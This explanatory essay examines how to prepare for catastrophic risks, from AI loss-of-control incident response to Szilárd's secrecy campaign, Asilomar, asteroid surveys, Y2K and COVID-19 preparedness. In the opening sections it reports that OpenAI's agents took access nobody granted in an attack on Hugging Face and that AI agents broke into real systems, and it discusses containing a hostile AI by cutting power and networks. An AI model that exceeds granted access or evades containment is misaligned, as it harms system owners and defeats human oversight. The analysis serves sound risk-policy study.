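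Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that even a very intelligent system would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and eventually robots to operate on a global scale. People could stop it by taking these away, without having to outthink it in every respect. Gruetzemacher divides the emergency into *containment*, which stops the system from operating freely, and *neutralisation*, which removes the threat before people restore normal services. The right form of containment depends on whether the AI is working against people or control was lost by accident, for example because many automated systems reacted to each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

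| Severity | An AI working against people | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Closer monitoring and isolation of the affected systems | Automatic off-switches and human checkpoints |
| Middle | Shutting down networks and cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and a split in the national network |
| Highest | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

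The measures for accidents resemble the automatic halts in stock markets and nuclear reactors, and engineers could begin installing them now with little political difficulty. The most extreme measures against a hostile AI would themselves be catastrophic, because a long power cut would threaten hospitals, water and food supplies for enormous numbers of people. Backup supplies would protect people during a shutdown and also make leaders more likely to order one in time, because they would know their country could survive it.

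Gruetzemacher accepts that regaining control would be impossible in some situations, and wants to make those situations rarer by relying on limits that intelligence cannot remove. Examples are power stations that people can shut down by hand and robots with hardware that requires cryptographic permission to operate. Machine-checked proofs also rely on such limits.

This is a serious research programme, but nobody has shown that it would work. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover how to detect an incident, although a response depends on detection, and he recognises that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide. Governments would also have to accept expensive restrictions on how they connect AI to infrastructure, and keep them in place for years while nothing goes wrong. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential when an AI system operates across borders.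 If only one country shut down its data centres, the system could keep running in another. Preparing for the worst cases would then require some of the cooperation that the sceptic considers unrealistic.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will face an AI adversary of this kind, because they distinguish between what a system can do and its power to affect the world. Companies and governments decide how much power to give it, and they usually adopt new technology slowly in dangerous fields. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, which would leave time to develop audits, access limits, fail-safes and other controls.

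Narayanan and Kapoor also think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make societies more fragile. Restrictions on who can have it are hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and if they fail, everyone who relied on them is unprepared. A few companies with exclusive control of AI would be obvious targets for theft and could abuse their position. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put most defences where the harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. They also expect AI to help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, as earlier automated tools have.

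Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Defenders found thousands of flaws first, and attackers have used few of them. Institutions have also been slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But slowness can hurt defenders more than attackers, because a hospital may need months to replace its software, while a criminal can use a new AI model without a board's approval. The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems have only the power people choose to give them, since OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had granted.

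The case for resilience is therefore strongest if AI systems don't become much more capable than the people and tools that defend against them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain true for a long time. But if METR is right that Anthropic's models were safe in July mainly because their capabilities were limited, it may not remain true for long unless capability growth slows or work on controlling AI systems speeds up greatly.

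## Two early warnings examined: Szilárd and Asilomar

Nobody can measure protection against a danger that has never occurred, so some of the best evidence comes from earlier attempts to prevent harm from a new technology. People often cite two of these attempts as successes. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, foresaw nuclear weapons more than a decade before anyone built one and tried to keep them from Nazi Germany. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Katja Grace, then a researcher at MIRI, studied both cases to find out whether these stories were true and what they could teach people working on AI safety.

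### How to judge a preparatory effort

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, separates several questions that people tend to merge when they ask whether an effort succeeded:

- Was the predicted problem real?
- Was the concern reasonable, given what people knew then?
- Did the effort meet its immediate goals, such as getting scientists to follow a rule?
- Did it meet its ultimate goal of preventing harm?
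- What was its counterfactual effect on that harm?

The answers can differ. A government that stockpiles vaccine against an epidemic that never comes may have had good reason to worry and may have acted in time, but it prevented nothing. In such cases, Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, because a false alarm can still show how well people prepare.

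The absence of a disaster proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 new technologies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that precautions would prevent half of the catastrophes. About 90 of the technologies would turn out harmless without precautions, and about 95 with them. Seeing a single technology turn out harmless therefore teaches us almost nothing about whether the precautions work, even though they halve the number of catastrophes. In 90 of the 95 harmless cases, the precautions prevented nothing, but they were not a waste, because nobody could know in advance which technologies were safe.

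### Six reasons to doubt early work on AI risk

Grace chose the cases partly to test an argument for pessimism. Alexander Berger, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had discussed with Grace what made early work on AI risk look unpromising. Grace focused on six features:

- *Novelty*: the predicted event is unlike problems that people have dealt with before.
- *Little scientific concern*: respected scientists are mostly not worried.
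- *A complex prediction*: the reasoning is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
- *A narrow solution*: the work has little value if the danger never appears.
- *Little feedback*: people get one attempt, with few chances to learn whether they are making progress.
- *Early action*: work begins fifteen years or more before the expected event.

Few known successes have all six features. *Examples of early action on risks*, from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, points out that this could mean either that such efforts usually fail or that people seldom make them. Three successes would be encouraging if there had been four attempts, but not if there had been 300.

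### Szilárd's secret patent

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after he fled Germany for Britain. If a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom. After 80 rounds of doubling, the reaction would involve about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

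In 1934 Szilárd applied for a British patent on the idea and asked the War Office to keep it secret. It declined, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936 after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists considered the scheme unworkable, suspected Szilárd of wanting to make money, and found the idea of secrecy in science alien.

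They had good reason to doubt the physics. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilárd did not know of any element that would sustain the reaction. One of the patent's examples passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium without multiplying them, and it relied on a paired neutron that nobody had observed. A reader of the blog replied that Ernest Rutherford had suggested such paired particles in 1920, so they were less eccentric than they now seem. Another example would have multiplied neutrons but used more energy than it released. By December 1938 even Szilárd had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had discovered *fission*, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus.

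Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Weart describes it as an attempt to control how others used the idea. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted to interest the British military in funding research. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, leaves the question open because the patent achieved neither aim.

Szilárd's years of thought prepared him to recognise what fission meant. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that after hearing about fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. By then Szilárd's head start in physics had almost no value, but he was still well ahead of most colleagues in thinking about what to do if the reaction worked.

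### The campaign for secrecy

As early as 1935, Szilárd proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

In January 1939 Szilárd took the idea to Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not a remote possibility if it means that people may die.

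Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was the main competitor. Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his fission research, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. On 15 March, as they finished their papers, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to a delay, and at the end of the month Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results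 privately. Several leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, which published most of the important American physics.

The French refused. Weart reconstructs their reasons from letters and interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to publish first to attract money for their research. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. Finally, a news release about a different kind of neutron emission, too weak to sustain a chain reaction, had made it look as if the Americans had already announced the key result.

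In April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. The Columbia group gave up and published too. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research, and the news may have encouraged Soviet research as well. Weart concludes that the plan came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

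The French were partly in a trust dilemma, and they had seen little sign that everyone else would hold back. An early letter from Fermi might have helped, because Joliot-Curie's team would have taken his support more seriously than Szilárd's.

A second attempt went better. In 1940 Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also pressed for secrecy about Fermi's finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. This made graphite a promising *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to hold back a paper that had in effect predicted plutonium, the easiest material to make a bomb from.

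Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards plutonium without realising its significance. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any order from the government. Breit's task was much easier than Szilárd's because he needed only a few editors to agree, could promise authors that the record would eventually show who had been first, and made his request while France was falling to the German army.

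### Whether secrecy slowed Germany

The strongest claim for the campaign is that it kept Fermi's result on graphite out of print. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests the war might have gone differently if Fermi's result had been published.

Later research weakens this claim. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) finds that American and German scientists both used an incorrect figure to analyse their measurements, and that German graphite was too impure to work as a moderator. Seeing Fermi's result might have led the Germans to purify their graphite, so secrecy could still have helped. But Ord notes that Soviet scientists reported graphite's good properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and rival programmes that could have used the information apparently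 didn't notice. German scientists also worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner.

According to MIRI, Grace judges that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord describes several of these reasons. German scientists arranged their uranium inefficiently and didn't try the best layout until February 1945. They seem never to have considered the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb needs. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water. Germany also never committed as much to its project as the United States, which employed about 125,000 people on its own at the peak.

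In 1940 nobody outside Germany knew any of this, so the secrecy was a reasonable precaution. But Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein calls the self-censorship campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because the physicists' screening system gradually developed into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set up this secrecy expected it to be temporary, but much of it outlasted the war.

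### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilárd had drafted. It warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and urged American research. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October, according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

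The letter met its immediate goal, but the committee did little. Ord puts American spending on the project at $15 million over the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion over the next three. British scientists did more than the letter to bring about this increase. In 1941 they concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent a report to Washington, where the committee's chairman filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and convinced influential Americans that the report was right. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, then took control of the work and expanded it.

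Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time if nobody had sent the letter, since another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Ord gives Szilárd more credit, listing him among the individuals who changed the shape of the project, but Ord's spending figures fit Wellerstein's view better.

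The letter is also hard to classify as risk reduction. It made sense as protection against Germany being the only country with the bomb. If the main worry was nuclear weapons in anyone's hands, a letter that sped up their development would have made matters worse. Amodei's case against pausing AI development has the same weakness, because it relies partly on the danger that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first.

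### The moratorium on genetic engineering

In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined molecule into live bacteria. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object that this could be extremely dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and stopped the experiment.

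A year later Herbert Boyer described a much simpler way of joining DNA from any two organisms to make *recombinant DNA*. Scientists at the meeting where he spoke were excited and alarmed. They voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and it formed a committee led by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, until a conference could assess the danger.

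Grace finds that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many disliked it and nobody enforced it. They achieved its immediate goal by coordinating, so the case gives little support to the argument that societies should rely on preparation because rivals never hold back together. But the scientists gave up fairly little, since the moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Its sponsors also included many of the leading molecular biologists.

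Scientists, lawyers and journalists attended the conference in February 1975. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that it would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. On the last night a law professor frightened many of those present by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their research hurt anyone. The next day they voted overwhelmingly for the organisers' recommendations. Two Nobel laureates, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, voted against, as did Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer. Cohen later complained that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak, so the consensus may have been weaker than the vote suggests.

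The recommendations ended the moratorium and matched precautions to risk. Riskier experiments required laboratories with stricter containment and weakened bacteria that were not expected to survive outside them. Scientists were to postpone a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made its guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. As experiments kept proving safe, officials relaxed the rules, which now place few limits on such work.

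### A danger that turned out not to exist

The dangers that led to Asilomar were close to non-existent. Biologists later learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. The precautions therefore prevented no epidemic and had almost no effect on the harm they were meant to avert.

Experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known in 1975 that the risk was low. Some argued at the time that artificial organisms would be at a disadvantage in nature, and biologists already knew that laboratory mutants tend to be weak. Grace tentatively sides with the majority of scientists at the time, who thought the risk worth acting on. Asilomar's organisers were probably reasonable but wrong, whereas Szilárd was right on poor evidence when he filed his patent.

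Asilomar had other benefits. Researchers from other fields had been entering biology with little training in handling microbes, and the guidelines forced them to learn. Berg also thinks the scientists' openness won public trust and helped them avoid stricter regulation. MIRI notes that whether avoiding it was good for society depends on whether such research is better left unregulated.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may have protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. By contrast, Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells people who use insulin to be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar, because genetically engineered microbes now make the drug. Asilomar deserves some of that credit if it prevented a political ban on the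 research. It may have, since members of Congress showed interest in a ban and Cambridge, Massachusetts, briefly imposed one. If no lasting ban was likely, the moratorium may have slightly delayed engineered insulin.

The conference's narrow agenda also had a drawback. Grace reports Baltimore's view that fear of recombinant weapons probably drew attention away from weapons made from natural pathogens, which are likely to be more effective. During the same decade, the Soviet Union was secretly building Biopreparat, a biological weapons program.

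### Whether the precautions would have been enough

If recombinant bacteria had been dangerous, the guidelines would have helped somewhat, but Grace is unsure whether they would have helped enough. For example, the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers had believed.

How much a partial safeguard helps also depends on how much harm each escape does. Grace imagines organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve that rate. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions solve half the problem, because ten years bring about 60 outbreaks instead of 120. If the first escape destroys civilisation, the same precautions delay the disaster by only about a month.

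The mathematics is unforgiving. If escapes happen at random at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of getting through *t* months without one is

P(no escape) = *e*^(−λ*t*)

At one escape a month, the chance of surviving a year is about six in a million. Halving the rate raises that chance to about one in 400. For a 90% chance of surviving a century, the laboratories would have to make escapes more than 11,000 times rarer. A safeguard that works very well against ordinary accidents can therefore be nearly useless when a single failure would be fatal.

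The scientists might have chosen stricter measures if the experiments had looked more dangerous. They had several levels of precaution and could have moved experiments to a higher one. It is much less clear whether they could have stopped a large part of the field indefinitely, and their success in pausing for a few months is little evidence either way.

Grace found several reasons for doubt. Many of the scientists mainly wanted to avoid outside regulation, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, noticed that researchers considered their own experiments safe but accepted that other people's might not be. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that safety worries had led to the meeting, but that most participants were more excited by the prospect of doing the research.

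### How AI compares in 2026

In 2015, when Grace compared these cases with AI, few AI researchers were leading work on its risks, and most of that work concerned dangers many years away. Much has changed since. The table below draws on AI Impacts for Szilárd's patent and on Grace for Asilomar, and adds AI as of the end of 2026.

| Feature | Szilárd's patent | Asilomar | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
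| Novelty | High | Moderate, since dangerous microbes were familiar | High for loss of control, lower for cyberattacks |
| Little scientific concern | Yes | No | No |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow solution | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Little feedback | Yes | Mostly | No for moderate failures, yes for the worst |
| Fifteen or more years ahead | Possibly | No | No, for most current work |

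AI today is more like the Asilomar case than like Szilárd's patent. Chief scientists of leading companies have signed a public statement calling for ways to control the pace of development, and AI agents have broken into real computer systems. The features Berger identified are therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than they were in 2015.

Shared concern has not had the same effect in AI, however. The biologists stopped the experiments that worried them, whereas AI companies have mostly asked governments to help them slow down. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about catastrophic risks, suspects that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because the field was small then and faced less competition and commercial pressure. Berg has advised scientists to find common ground with the public before commercial interests become involved, but in AI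 they became involved years ago. Loke found the Szilárd and Asilomar cases unusually successful as self-governance, but scientists can govern themselves well for a few months and still be unable to give up something they badly want.

Asilomar is also a reason to favour measures that are useful even if the feared danger never appears. Better laboratory habits were worth having anyway, and the same is true of software patches, backup power and machine-checked code. A long pause in AI development, like Szilárd's secrecy, is valuable mainly if the danger is real, so it takes stronger evidence to justify.

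The comparison with Asilomar is most misleading when it comes to feedback from experience. Officials could safely relax the Asilomar rules because thousands of experiments with broadly similar organisms had caused no serious harm. AI developers also learn from incidents, but those incidents involve current models, and the next ones will be more capable. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models in July mainly to their limited capabilities. A long run without a catastrophe would therefore be a weaker reason to relax precautions for AI than it was for recombinant DNA.

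## The wider record of preparing for disasters

Szilárd's campaign and the Asilomar conference are famous cases and may not be typical. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked for other efforts to prevent severe, unfamiliar problems decades in advance, made without broad scientific support or much feedback. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) reports that 10 to 20 hours of research produced no clear new example. Other disaster preparations are less like early work on AI risk but have measurable results, so they are better evidence of whether preparation works.

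### A search for similar cases

Korzekwa collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for good suggestions. The leads included Switzerland's mountain fortifications, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and attempts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each lead and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: the six features that Berger had discussed with Grace and the severity of the threat. Each lead's overall score is a weighted average of these ratings.

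| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 |
| Little feedback | 10 |
| Complex prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | 3 |
| Severity | 2 |
| Little scientific concern | 2 |
| Narrow solution | 2 |

The leads scored 5.6 out of 10 on average. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, just below the 7.24 that Korzekwa gave Szilárd for comparison.

A high score means an effort resembled early work on AI risk, not that it succeeded. Safety planning at the Fukushima nuclear plant scored 6.74, although a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's defences in 2011. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, scored 5.99. Clair Patterson, whose research helped get lead out of petrol, scored only 3.74, largely because the harm had already begun.

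The scores are also very rough. Korzekwa gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one was 80% larger on average. More than half of the leads would have exceeded Szilárd's score at their high estimates.

The top-ranked lead shows how a half-hour review can get a date wrong. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use could make microbes resistant. AI Impacts dates this warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors had already reported resistant staphylococci by 1942. Korzekwa's scale gives 9.6 points for acting 20 years ahead and 2.75 for acting with no lead time. If the rating assumed 20 years' notice, correcting it would lower the overall score by about three points and put the case well below average.

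Past efforts to prepare for disasters differed most from AI risk work in how much feedback people received. Even when people seemed to have only one attempt, they could usually learn something beforehand. New Orleans had been through other hurricanes before Katrina struck in 2005, and Swiss planners could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

AI Impacts suggests two explanations. Feedback may be abundant in nearly all such work, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect it too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because the first failure to control a sufficiently capable system could leave no chance to try again. Both may be partly right, since AI developers can learn from moderate failures but perhaps not from the worst ones.

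The survey found too few early efforts of this kind to calculate a failure rate, so it doesn't show whether they usually fail. Some of the most promising leads also have no outcome yet, including Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and efforts to protect power grids from severe solar storms. The results are more consistent with people seldom trying than with people trying often and failing. But forgotten failures leave few records, so a search this short would probably have missed them.

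### Finding dangerous asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre across could ruin harvests around the world and cause mass starvation. Astronomers estimate that an impact this severe happens once or twice in a million years. Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects of that size by 2008, and *Defending Planet Earth* (National Academies, 2010) reported that the agency was close to the goal by 2009. *Asteroid census reduces risk to Earth* (Cooper, 2011) reported that astronomers had found 93% of the large asteroids and that none of them posed a risk. *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (NASA, 2025) lists 874 discoveries and an estimated 50 still to find, so the search is about 95% complete.

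The search made people safer only in the sense that they now know more. SpaceRef explains that any given asteroid either will or will not hit Earth in the next century, and finding it reveals which. If severe impacts happen once or twice in a million years, the chance of one in any century is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000. Ruling out 95% of the candidates lowers that estimate to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* puts the remaining risk from asteroids at an average of 91 deaths a year, or 64 by a later estimate. Nearly every year has no deaths, and most of the average comes from the very small chance of a disaster.

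The survey of large asteroids has prevented no impact, because none of those it found was on course to hit Earth. It was still a good investment, since it could have given people decades to deflect one that was. In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. An asteroid a kilometre across would have roughly 240 times the volume, so the test does not prove that anyone could deflect the most dangerous kind.

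Progress on finding smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region, has been slower. Leonard David, a space journalist, describes a 2005 law that required NASA to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres by the end of 2020. By August 2025 NASA had found 11,373 and estimated that 14,000 remained, so it had found about 45% of the estimated total, and some estimates are lower. A space telescope designed to find them should help, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that a shortage of money delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. The law set a clear goal and made an agency responsible for it, but this was not enough without funding.

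### The year-2000 computer repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that this *Y2K problem* would cause power cuts, bank failures and worse. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion on repairs. Estimates for the whole world run as high as $500 billion. When the date changed, the failures were mostly minor. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

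Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the repairs worked. He had a professional stake in the answer, but he gives specific examples. When a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 as a test, the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. About three of those (4%) had faults that would have affected them in 2000. Kraft considered all the controllers critical, so even a few faults mattered.

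Some faults survived the repairs. Software at nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. These cases show that the bug was real, but not that leaving it alone would have caused a catastrophe, since operators could fix many failures by restarting a machine or setting the date by hand.

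The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he recommends repairing a few critical systems in advance and fixing the rest only if they fail, an approach called "fix on failure". His main evidence is that countries, schools and small businesses that did little had few serious problems. Italy, for example, repaired only critical systems, and its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Quiggin also argues that the warnings should have lost credibility before the deadline. Consultants at the Gartner Group expected 35% of failures to happen during 1999, but no critical system failed that year.

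The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank supported, compared Y2K spending per telephone line in 50 countries, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how many automated systems each country had. Sweden spent $318 per line, the United States about $195, Italy $97, Venezuela $38 and Bulgaria $2, yet the outcomes were broadly similar.

This comparison is less damaging to the repairs than it looks, for several reasons:

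- *Late starters paid less.* In 1996 repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2. Better tools later cut this to a few cents, so a country could spend much less and get the same work done.
- *Early repairs helped everyone.* When a manufacturer corrected a product for its American customers, Italian customers could use the corrected version too.
- *Some countries relied on people.* They switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty over the new year.
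- *Countries hid problems.* The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to an official website, although reliable news services had found many there.

Quiggin replies that if waiting for others' tools was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. Waiting may have been right for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools. Hidden problems are also a weak defence of the spending, since no country could have hidden a collapse of its banks or power grid.

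Repairing critical systems was therefore probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of ordinary equipment was not. Better information might have saved money. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower, but by then organisations had spent most of the money. Nobody knows how much of it was wasted. When Quiggin looked back after 25 years in *Y2K*, he found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

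The best argument against the Y2K spending is that it is sensible to fix failures such as a wrong date on an invoice after they happen. That argument does not apply to existential risks, because nobody can fix a failure that kills everyone. For these risks, it is still worth running inexpensive tests of whether a feared problem is real before spending heavily to prevent it.

### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

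The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom ranked second. Both later lost a far larger share of their populations to COVID-19 than New Zealand, which had ranked 35th.

Early studies suggested that this was part of a pattern. In 2020 Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, handled the first months of the pandemic. Najmul Haider and colleagues found that neither the index nor a similar assessment tracked how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it.

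Comparing reported deaths is unfair to well-prepared countries. They tend to be rich, with older populations, and COVID-19 is far deadlier for old people. They also count deaths more completely. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while governments reported only 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose infection kills 3% of people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. In an unprepared country where 4% of people are over 65 and half the population is infected, about 1,080 people per million die. In a well-prepared country where 20% are over 65 and only a quarter of the population is infected, 1,700 per million die, half as many as if half its population had been infected. If the unprepared country records only a third of its deaths and the well-prepared country records all of them,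 the unprepared country's official figure is 360 per million, and the well-prepared country's death rate appears nearly five times as high.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in 2023. They used estimates of *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period, and compared each country's total with the total expected from its age structure. After also allowing for national income, they found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. But the result did not hold when they used other estimates of excess deaths, which relied more on official reports. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the index.

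A large 2022 study by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues also allowed for age and unreported infections, but found no meaningful association across 177 countries between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Even excellent laboratories and detailed plans achieve less if leaders ignore the plans or the public doesn't follow official advice.

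None of these studies can show how the same country would have fared with better preparation. But they suggest that scores for a country's plans and facilities poorly predict how it will perform in an emergency. Much AI preparation so far consists of published frameworks and promises, which may also be poor predictors.

Scientific research before the pandemic has a better record. Years of work on related coronaviruses and on messenger RNA vaccines helped companies produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented nearly 20 million deaths in its first year. Earlier research deserves only part of the credit, since the emergency also brought enormous funding and effort. Without that research, though, the vaccines would probably have arrived later.

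### What prevention saves in natural disasters

Floods, storms and earthquakes provide the best measurements of the benefits of preparation, because they happen often and insurers, engineers and governments record the damage. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American nonprofit, estimated that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save $6 for every dollar spent. The figure was about $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. These estimates come mainly from engineering models that compare the expected losses of a building or town with and without an improvement, such as raising houses above flood level.

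Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used actual damage instead. They combined records of federal spending, disaster losses and presidential votes in American counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether a county suffered less damage after it received more money for preparedness, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for changes that affected the whole country.

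Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Nationally, 1% of that spending was $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that next term. The benefits continue for years but shrink as flood walls and other improvements wear out. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saved about $15 in total, after allowing for wear and for the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

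The margin of error on their estimate is wide, implying a saving of roughly $1.60 to $13 in a single term. The $15 is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If officials choose the best projects first, the next one will save less. The grants in the engineering study have a similar bias, because applicants usually have to show that expected benefits exceed costs. Still, two studies with very different methods both found that prevention pays for itself, so the United States was probably doing too little of it.

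### Why governments prevent too little

From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra argue that this is because voters reward relief spending and ignore preparedness spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending the same amount on preparedness would have prevented about $400,000 of damage and won no votes.

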